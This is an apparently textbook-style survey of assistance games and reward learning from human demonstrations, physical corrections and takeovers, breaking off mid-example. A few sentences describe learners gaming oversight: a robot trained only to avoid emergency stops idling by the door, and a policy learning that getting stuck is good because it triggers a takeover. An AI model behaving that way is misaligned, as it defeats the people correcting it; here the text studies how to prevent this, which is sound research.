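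A player's *best response* is the policy with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Under the demonstration-by-expert assumption, the person does whatever earns the most on their own turn. The robot's best response is then to do ordinary IRL and plan for the mean θ in the deployment phase. If the person is a noisy expert, the same argument leads to Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann formula.

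This justifies IRL only if the person behaves as though the robot weren't there. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that most people would probably behave differently if they knew their new robot toy was watching. Testing the assumption within the game means asking whether an expert demonstration is the person's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

### Paperclips and staples

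In the office-supplies example from the previous section, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each before the robot makes its larger batch.

Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. An expert therefore makes staples if θ is below 0.5 and paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices tie. A robot that assumes an expert responds as follows:

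| The person makes | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total value of both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ below 0.5, mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | θ = 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | θ above 0.5, mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

A person who knows how the robot will respond is choosing between the totals in the last column. Making one of each is best when 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ) is below 51, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot's 50 of each are worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

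This proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem that, in some games, the best response to a robot that assumes expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over those that earn the most reward.

The robot doesn't need to know that the person is teaching. When it sees one of each, it wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. The mean of the true range is also 0.5, so it still makes the right batch. Neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

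The gain in this example is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with an expert and about 69.27 with a person who teaches. Even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise the average only to 69.28. Teaching becomes less worthwhile as the person's own output grows. If the person made 40 items instead of two, they would make equal numbers only for θ between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The most informative of the three rules does worse on average than the expert's. Under this rule, which the previous section assumed, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, which divides the possible values evenly among the three signals. It averages only 68.1 because the robot too often makes a mixed batch for someone who clearly prefers one product.

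### Demonstrations designed to teach

It is possible to check every option with three actions each, but not in a larger task. An exact solution has to keep track of the robot's beliefs as well as the state of the world, because each step of the demonstration changes both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give an approximate rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

chosen trajectory = the τ that maximises φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

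Here φ(τ) gives the feature totals of the trajectory τ. The first term is the reward the demonstration earns. In the second, φ_θ gives the average feature totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets how much teaching counts compared with earning reward. Because a maximum-entropy learner matches average features, the person should produce a single trajectory whose feature totals are close to the average over many trajectories.

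Suppose a person drives a robot around a room for ten steps. Each step by the window is worth 1, each step by the fireplace is worth 0.9, and moving between them takes no time. An expert spends all ten steps at the window. But a maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 predicts that someone with these preferences would spend only about 5.25 steps there, because the two places are almost equally good, so from ten it infers that the fireplace is much worse. Spending five steps at each place earns 9.5 instead of 10, but the learner then infers that the places are equally good, which is nearly right. With η = 0.5, the rule scores the even split at 9.4 and the expert's demonstration at −12.6. The learner's estimate matters if the robot later starts beside the fireplace, far from the window, because it may be better off staying where it is.

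Their experiment used a grid with the same structure. A simulated person drove the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The features measured closeness to three or ten known points, and the researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anything else. The teacher visited both good areas. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives the averages:

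| | 3 features, expert | 3 features, teacher | 10 features, expert | 10 features, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the inferred reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With ten features, teaching cut the regret by nearly three quarters but the error in the learned reward by only 13%. The robot learned enough to act well but was still wrong about much of what the person valued, which may matter if it later moves to a different map. The regret also covers only the robot's half of the game, so it leaves out the reward the teacher gave up while demonstrating.

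A follow-up experiment varied the β that the robot assumes. Teaching worked best at intermediate values, where the robot allows for some mistakes and the person can use a wider range of trajectories to convey the reward. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing. If β is very large, the robot expects only the optimal trajectory. Many different rewards have the same optimal trajectory, so the person cannot show the robot which reward is correct.

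Unlike a real person, the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used and exactly what it would infer from any path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the expert assumption. In this 2012 method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, the teacher chooses only the starting states, and an expert then acts optimally from each one. For example, the teacher could put the mug down next to the rug and let the robot watch an ordinary walk from there.

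### How people teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, tested whether people really do demonstrate differently when they are teaching. Their model assumes that a teacher imagines an observer who uses ordinary IRL:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(observer infers this reward | demonstration)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the clearest demonstration. The same idea applies to teaching with examples. For teaching the concept of even numbers, the examples 2, 18 and 202 are better than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit the concept.

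In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 60 online participants navigate a small grid with three possible goals. They told half to reach a given goal and half to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal already reveals it, but the second group still preferred paths that made the goal clear early. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the second group entered from the more revealing side on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

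The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants simply played. The others knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would be added to their own bonus. This is close to the two-phase game, with a human partner in place of the robot. The teachers walked over more of the safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the players. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is not teaching, recovered the reward better from the teachers' paths than from the players'.

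Walking over an extra safe tile loses no points, and both groups won about the same number. The experiment shows that people will teach when doing so barely lowers their score, but not that they would accept a lower reward to teach, as the person in the office does when θ is 0.49.

Two years later, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the recorded paths from the second experiment to new participants, who had to say which colours were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. Seeing a teacher's path instead of a player's multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, and being told to expect teaching multiplied them by 1.14.

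If the observers had been interpreting the paths as teaching, the instruction should have helped more with the teachers' paths than with the players', but the study found no clear sign of this. The instruction may simply have made people look more carefully. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrations, and a learner gets it without knowing that anyone is teaching.

### Mistaking one kind of person for the other

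A robot could still try to learn more from a demonstration by assuming that the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that this is the riskier assumption. They call a person *literal* if they simply do the task and *pedagogic* if they choose demonstrations to inform a robot that takes them literally. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

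In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started with even odds, a literal robot concludes there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot concludes that the grass is certainly off limits, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. People make similar inferences from language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. We assume some is left, because a friend who wanted to inform us would otherwise have said they ate it all.

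Suppose the robot then has its own trip to make. Crossing the grass gains 10 if it is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't, and the pavement gains nothing. The literal robot crosses even after seeing someone on the pavement, because 10/3 − 8/3 is slightly above zero. The average payoffs are:

| Person | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 3 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 |
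| Literal | Pedagogic | 2.5 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairs always come in this order, sometimes with ties, in any game where the players share a payoff. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person teaches in order to do better with a literal robot than a literal person would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. The proof requires only that the person's attempt to teach does no harm, not that they are an ideal teacher.

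So taking a teacher literally is never worse than looking for lessons in ordinary behaviour. But a designer can't choose a robot from the theorem alone, because the choice also depends on how common teachers are. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 2 with a pedagogic person and loses 0.5 with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than a fifth of people teach.

The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan ran both robots on the coloured-tile data from the 2016 experiment and measured how often each identified the correct reward function. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with players than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot on the teachers' demonstrations, which should have favoured the pedagogic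 robot. That difference was not statistically significant, so the data show no benefit from assuming that people are teaching, but they don't show that the assumption is harmful when people are.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the players better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the teachers better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

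### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, in which each action is sometimes literal and sometimes pedagogic. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either the purely literal or the purely pedagogic model, but the robot that used it identified the reward no more accurately.

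They use a small example to explain how this can happen, with two possible objectives, A and B, and three possible demonstrations. Only people with objective A give the first demonstration, only people with objective B give the third, and people with either objective sometimes give the second. In the data, one of the three people with objective A gives the second demonstration, as do two of the six people with objective B.

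One model of people has exactly the right frequency for each demonstration. A second model wrongly assumes that people with objective B give the second demonstration two thirds of the time. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely. But the robot needs a model only to interpret the second demonstration, because the other two already reveal the objective. Starting from even odds, the accurate model leaves the robot at 50–50 after the second demonstration. The inaccurate model gives objective B a probability of two thirds, and two of the three people who gave that demonstration happen to have objective B. The inaccurate model therefore assigns a probability of 0.148 to the correct objectives of all nine people, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model.

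The inaccurate model does better partly because its mistake makes up for a wrong prior. The robot assumed even odds, but six of the nine people had objective B. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have reached two thirds. The example still shows that predicting behaviour well doesn't guarantee inferring correctly what people want. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this.

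### Limits of a literal robot

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot has a weakness of its own, which they call an *inference ceiling*. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the grass is allowed, but it is actually off limits. The person can only take the pavement, and a literal robot knows that someone who was free to use the grass would take the pavement half the time. Its probability that the grass is off limits rises from 20% to 33% and no further, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. In general, with a perfectly rational person, the ceiling is:

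m × b / (m × b + k × b′)

Here b is the prior probability of the true goal and b′ that of the alternative. The person has k equally good actions under the true goal and m under the alternative, and the action they take is good under both. In the grass example, k is 1 and m is 2. A pedagogic robot has no such ceiling here, because it treats the choice of the pavement as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fisac also argue that a robot that interprets actions this way responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

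They tested this on a block-building task with simulated players, so their results don't answer Milli and Dragan's evidence about real people. The ceiling is also most serious when the robot has to act after a single observation. With a separate demonstration phase, the person can take the pavement again, which brings the literal robot to 50% after a second walk and 67% after a third. The pedagogic robot's mistake with a literal person is harder to undo. After one walk on the pavement, it assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed, and no later evidence can raise that. A model that allows for mistakes would let it recover, but only after the person happens to walk on the grass.

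### Signals that need an agreement

Teaching can even convey information unrelated to the demonstrated task. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a map containing lava, but the same is true in the kitchen example. Demonstrations in the kitchen gave the robot no evidence about the vase penalty, which is equally likely to be 0 or 5. Suppose the detour round the rug can pass the table on either side, and both sides take the same time. The person and the robot could agree that passing on the left means the penalty is 0 and passing on the right means it is 5.

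With this code, the robot takes the short way down the hall when the penalty is 0 and the long way when it is 5, for an average return of −4. Without it, the robot always takes the long way and gets −5. The arrangement without a code is worse but still stable, because each player is responding as well as possible to the other. If the robot ignores which side the person takes, the person gains nothing by choosing carefully, and if the person chooses at random, the robot gains nothing by paying attention.

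The code works just as well with left and right swapped. If the person uses one version and the robot the other, the robot takes the wrong way every time and averages −6.5, worse than with no code. Someone who has never met the robot can't know which version it uses. The signals that Ho and colleagues observed are safer because they don't depend on an agreement. Someone who keeps walking back and forth over orange tiles gives evidence that orange is safe, even to an observer who has never considered that the person might be teaching.

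### What a watching robot misses

People also teach in ways other than demonstrating. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts people's statements about how to teach a robot into five kinds of signal. People reward or criticise what the robot did, adjust its attempt, give it an example to follow, tell it facts about the task, or deliberately leave it to try on its own. A robot that only watches and listens can use an example or a fact, but the other three signals need the robot to try something itself. The robot can do this during the learning phase of the two-phase game, but the robot in the grid experiment only watched.

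In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that only academics collect their training data, stop, and then run the system on a separate test. Developers of working systems keep adjusting them as their goals and the world change.

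## Corrections and takeovers during deployment

A robot can start work with its current estimate of the reward and keep learning from the people around it, who may push its arm, take over the joystick or press stop when they see it going wrong. These interventions provide evidence that ordinary demonstrations lack, because they show that the person rejected what the robot was about to do. Since people step in only when something bothers them, the times they don't intervene are also evidence about the reward.

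### Learning from a push

A robot arm is carrying a mug to the table, and its owner pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. Many arms that are safe to touch give way and then return to the planned path when the owner lets go, so the owner has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about the reward.

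A push is a force at one moment, while the reward scores a whole trajectory. The method therefore starts by estimating the trajectory the person had in mind:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and U is the push, which is zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path, and μ sets the size of the change, so a shove at one point becomes a gentle dip around it. The model of the person is the Boltzmann formula with a cost for effort:

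P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ gives the feature totals of a trajectory, and θ gives their weights. Because of the effort term, the person may stop pushing before the path is perfect. The exact denominator runs over every possible trajectory, which takes too long to compute while the arm is moving, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it using only the robot's own plan. With a prior that keeps θ near its starting value, the most probable weights follow a simple rule:

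new θ = θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Suppose the only feature is the mug's average height, in units of 10 cm. The plan averages 5, the pushed path averages 3, the weight starts at 0, and α is 0.1. The new weight is −0.2, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the trip. The rule runs repeatedly while the person pushes, so the penalty on height keeps growing until they let go.

Ten people at Berkeley pushed a seven-joint robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its plan, and the learning robot came closer to the desired path. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the other robot, but did not find it easier to predict. The test favoured the learning robot because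 the researchers chose the goal in each task and showed it to the participants, and the robot's objective included only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting.

With more features, a push can teach the robot a preference the person didn't intend. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table, and the rule then penalises closeness to both. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) worked on reducing this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* deals with the connections between successive pushes, which earlier online methods ignore. For example, someone may lift the arm over a laptop and then push it back down on the other side, and neither push alone shows what they want.

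*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) points out that even a clear correction may not show how the person wants the robot to behave in general. Someone who pulls the robot's arm up to save a glass doesn't want it to carry every mug at shoulder height.

### Keeping track of what a push leaves uncertain

The rule gives one set of weights and no measure of confidence. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced the fixed α with the gain of a Kalman filter. For a single weight with variance P, and ignoring any drift in the person's preferences, the filter works as follows:

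new θ = θ + K[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

K = PH / (H²P + N)

new P = (1 − KH)P

N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections. H measures how much the feature total of the person's intended path would change if the weight changed. When H is large, the path is highly informative about the weight.

Suppose one push reduces the time over the laptop by 1 and the time over the table by 1. Both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1, and N is 1. If H is 2 for the laptop and 0.5 for the table, K is 0.4 for both, so both weights move to −0.4. But the variance falls to 0.2 for the laptop and only to 0.8 for the table, so the robot is much less sure about the table. If a second push shows that the person likes the robot to cross the table, the table's weight will respond more strongly than the laptop's would, with a gain of 0.33 against 0.22.

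When the corrections stop, Losey and O'Malley's robot considers its estimate and versions of it with one weight a standard deviation higher or lower, then plans for the worst of them. In this example, the worst table weight is −1.29 and the worst laptop weight is −0.85, so the robot is more reluctant to cross the table than the laptop. That is sensible if a mistake would be serious. But if the person didn't mind the robot crossing the table, it will keep avoiding the table because of an accidental side effect of one push.

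The tests used simulated people who moved a single point of the robot's path towards where they wanted it. This violated the filter's assumption that corrections are noisy attempts at the best path, but the filter still learned faster than the fixed rule.

### Evidence from the places the robot goes

Corrections fill some of the gaps in coverage because they come from states the robot reaches by following its own plan. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle in imitation learning to DAgger, a method in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner visits.

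The kitchen demonstrations gave no evidence about the vase in the hall. The short way, past the vase, takes 3 steps and the long way takes 5. Suppose the engineer's prior gives 70% to a vase penalty of 0 and 30% to a penalty of 5. The robot takes the short way, and the person grabs it and steers it the long way. With β = 1, this correction raises the probability of the higher penalty from 30% to 77%, without anyone having to foresee that the vase would matter when choosing the demonstrations.

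How much the robot learns from corrections depends on what it tries. If it considers the two penalties equally likely, it takes the long way on its own, and someone who doesn't mind the vase may never bother to correct a route that is only two steps longer. A cautious robot therefore gets less evidence about the things it avoids. Losey and O'Malley let the robot choose its starting position or the layout of a virtual room to get more informative corrections. In their simulations, if the laptop was too far from the planned path, a small correction didn't change the laptop feature, so the robot learned nothing about it.

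### What silence and timing reveal

Someone watching a robot makes a decision each time they leave it alone. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a model of that decision, from a method called *MILE* (2025). In simplified form:

P(takeover) = F(value of the person's own action − value of the action they expect from the robot − c)

F is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50% and 2 to 98%, and c is the effort of stepping in. The formula uses the action the person *expects* from the robot because they usually can't see its plan.

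MILE uses this formula to train a policy, but a learner could also use it to infer a reward. Suppose the robot in the two-route kitchen is visibly heading for the rug. Driving it around the rug instead would gain w − 2 in reward. The prior over the rug cost w is the same as before.

| What happens | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, c = 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| No takeover, c = 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
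| No takeover, c = 1, even chance that nobody is watching | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| No takeover, c = 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the person is attentive and can take over easily, the absence of a correction nearly rules out the high rug cost. It is much weaker evidence if the person may be in another room or if stepping in is a lot of trouble. A robot that counts every uninterrupted trip as approval will become too confident.

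The timing of takeovers is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and scored the robot's actions with a reference policy trained separately for each task. The robot's current action scored about the same whether or not people took over. Instead, people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed in the preceding steps.

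A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers in held-out data, while a rule based on the current action caught 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were takeovers, so the exact timing of takeovers is still mostly unexplained. A person who doesn't intervene just after a mistake may only not have lost patience yet, and the action just before a takeover may not be the one that bothered them.

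An emergency stop gives even less information, because the person doesn't show what the robot should do instead. A robot that learned only to avoid being stopped could stay by the kitchen door all day. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports that methods of this kind work well when interventions are highly informative and get worse as they become less informative.

### When no reward explains the correction

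Suppose the kitchen also has a 9-step route along the far wall, and the person takes over and drives the robot that way because a dog is asleep beside the usual 5-step detour. The learner's rewards include only steps and the rug, and all of them rank the 5-step detour above the 9-step route. With β fixed at 1, the learner still has to choose among these rewards, and its posterior over w = 0, 1 and 5 becomes 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71. It would reach the same posterior after an ordinary detour, so it wrongly treats avoiding the dog as evidence that the person dislikes crossing the rug.

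Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer β along with the reward. If people seem to act almost at random under every reward the robot can represent, the robot's set of rewards is probably missing something. In the kitchen example, suppose β is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability. The 9-step route has a probability of one third at β = 0 and at most 0.02 at β = 1. After the takeover, β = 0 has a probability of 0.98 and the posterior over w is 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, so the robot has learned almost nothing about the rug, as it should. As before, the scale of the rewards has to be fixed in advance.

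This calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so for pushes they use a shortcut. It compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, if a push of size 1 would have been enough, a push of size 1.1 gives β = 4.8. A push of size 3 gives β = 0.125, which suggests that most of the force was meant for something the robot doesn't represent. The method uses example pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that the known features explain the push. It then multiplies the usual weight update by a probability of this kind, so a push that the known features explain poorly hardly changes the reward.

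The robot's next step should depend on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person stop and ask for clarification. A robot that gets only occasional corrections may discard the ones it can't explain and carry on. Discarding a correction protects the reward estimate, but the robot then repeats whatever the person objected to, so asking seems better if the object might be fragile or the person might get hurt.

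Twelve people corrected a real robot arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot didn't have. In those two, estimating β led to significantly better final behaviour than keeping it fixed, while in the other two the difference was not significant. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated, but they did not feel that the robot understood the task better.

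The check fails when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In a separate test, people guided the arm to keep a coffee cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they were avoiding the laptop. Adding features makes this error more likely, because a richer set of rewards can explain almost any single correction. Only more varied corrections can then reveal the missing feature.

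### Moving the object instead of the robot

The person can close such a gap by teaching the robot the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an earlier method, FERL, in which the person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to beside it. A neural network learns the feature from a few of these traces.

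But dragging the arm away from the laptop also changes its distance to the table edge, the length of its path and its posture. A 2018 method reduced the confusion by updating only the feature that a push changed most, although this may not be the feature the person meant to correct. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person change the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects around, until they find the motion acceptable. If they slide the laptop aside, the path length and posture stay the same, so the robot can attribute the correction only to the laptop.

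In one experiment, a robot had to avoid a laptop, while a cup beside it didn't matter. When the robot was moved, none of the models learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the laptop was moved, a model given the gripper's position relative to each object learned something close to the correct feature. Two models that had to work out these relations themselves learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL didn't connect the change to the laptop at all.

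Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves, and they plan to study how other people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. They collect traces in extended reality, where a virtual robot can't damage anything. In a real home, people also move laptops to use them, so the robot would need to know whether a change to the scene is meant for it.

### Takeovers that train a policy

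Except for MILE and the methods for avoiding interventions, the methods in this section infer a reward or a feature of one. Much recent work with takeovers instead trains the robot's policy directly:

| Method | How it uses a takeover |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions |
| Sirius | Copies them, but gives different parts of the data different weights |
| RLIF | Gives the robot a negative reward when the person steps in |
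| HIL-SERL | Adds the person's actions to the demonstrations and uses both in reinforcement learning |
| PHIL | Treats what the robot would have done during the takeover as rejected |

Lin and colleagues describe the first four, and PHIL comes from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026). The reinforcement learning methods need a reward, but an engineer supplies it, usually as a signal that the task has succeeded. RLIF's negative reward trains the policy but does not describe what the person values.

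Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings show that copying takeovers is risky. On average, actions in takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in between 51.8 and 69.9% of corrections.

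A learner that infers rewards by assuming every correction improves on the robot's plan would have been wrong on 30 to 48% of these individual actions. But the scores count only the steps to success, so a slower but gentler action would count as worse. Some corrections also followed a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side.

The Q-OIL method gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to try similar ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the value of that bonus back to earlier states, and the robot would learn that getting stuck is good because it leads to a takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a second value estimate without the bonus and passing only that one back. On a task where two arms had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials, while the strongest alternative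 never completed the task.

Takeovers are harder still on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset takes control of a humanoid's body and hands when it is about to fail. Even skilled operators first hesitate or pull the hand back while they adjust to the robot's pose. HG-DAgger, which copied the takeovers, performed worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

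ROVE separates this adjustment from the recovery that follows. Its hand-set reward gives −1 for each step and −500 for a failure, with another −500 at the end of the adjustment so that the hesitation doesn't count as part of a successful recovery. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80% in 20 trials of wiping a whiteboard, and from 56.7 to 86.7% in 30 trials of putting bread in a toaster. Moving the extra penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered whiteboard success from 65 to 50%. This difference of three trials is weak evidence about where the boundary should go.

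Training a policy in this way makes sense when the engineer's reward covers everything that matters. Lin and colleagues go further and automate most of the interventions. Their robot reached an average success rate of 89.67% on five tasks with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. But if the robot's owner also cares about something the reward omits, such as crumbs on the counter, those rare takeovers are among the few chances for the robot to learn this. A method that uses them only to finish the task sooner doesn't learn a reward that could represent the preference.

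## Learning and acting at once in assistance games

Most robots that learn from corrections plan each time as if nobody will correct them again. They could do better by taking into account what they expect to learn. In the room where the way round the rug takes 7 steps, the robot gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71 to a rug penalty w of 0, 1 and 5. It crosses the rug for an expected return of −6.75, although knowing w would raise this by 0.71 on average. If it can first ask the person how much they mind, with a penalty of 0.5 for the time, its expected return rises to −6.54. Asking is therefore better than taking either route without asking, even though the question itself earns no reward.

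### The game and the robot's belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game in a general form that includes the two-phase game as a special case. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a transition model that depends on both players' actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both players receive. As in the two-phase game, θ is drawn at random at the start and only the human sees it. But in the general form both players can act at every step, and the definition does not divide the game into teaching and working phases.

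They contrast this with a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which a helper also has to work out a person's hidden goal. That model treats the person as part of the environment, so it leaves out any reason the person might have to teach.

In a general cooperative game with private information, each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen, so the computation needed to find the best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially. In an assistance game, the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem for a single planner who can't see part of the state. The planner is an imaginary coordinator who, at each step, gives the human a rule for turning θ into an action and tells the robot what to do.

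The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so a kitchen with 100 states and 3 possible rug costs has 300 hidden states. The number of joint moves grows faster. If the human has 4 actions, there are 4³ = 64 rules that assign an action to each rug cost. With 4 robot actions, the coordinator chooses among 64 × 4 = 256 joint moves instead of 16.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief. But the result applies to players who can agree on their policies before the game starts, which people don't do with a new robot.

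A simpler problem fixes the person's behaviour in advance, for example with the Boltzmann formula, and looks for the robot's best response. If b is the robot's belief about θ, the value of a situation is:

V(s, b) = max over a of [Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ E V(s′, b′)]

Here b′ is the robot's belief after it sees the person's next action. For brevity, the formula omits the person's action from the reward. In the room with the rug, asking changes b but not s. If b′ always equalled b, the formula would reduce to planning with the mean reward, which is right for a robot that will learn nothing more.

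The assistant may have to maintain beliefs about more than the reward. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant helps a person whose beliefs are biased, so it has to track that person's changing state of mind as well as the fixed parameters behind it. Standard planning and reinforcement learning methods often struggle with such large belief spaces.

### Asking, waiting and preparing

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive alignment strategy from before assistance games, which was to run IRL on a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the recovered reward. In the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with this kind of separation between learning a reward and acting on it. Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL.

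In *reward learning*, one module interacts with the person to estimate the reward, possibly as a whole distribution, and another acts on that estimate. Assistance merges the two modules. Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication must come before all the acting. An optimal assistant without this restriction could still communicate first and act afterwards, so it does at least as well.

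The main example is a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. The right pie gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one 0, and each hour until the pie is ready subtracts 2 from the reward.

| Plan | Hours | Chance of the right pie | Expected value |
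|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling | 2 | 1/3 | −0.67 |
| Wait, ask, then bake | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 2 | 1 | 6 |

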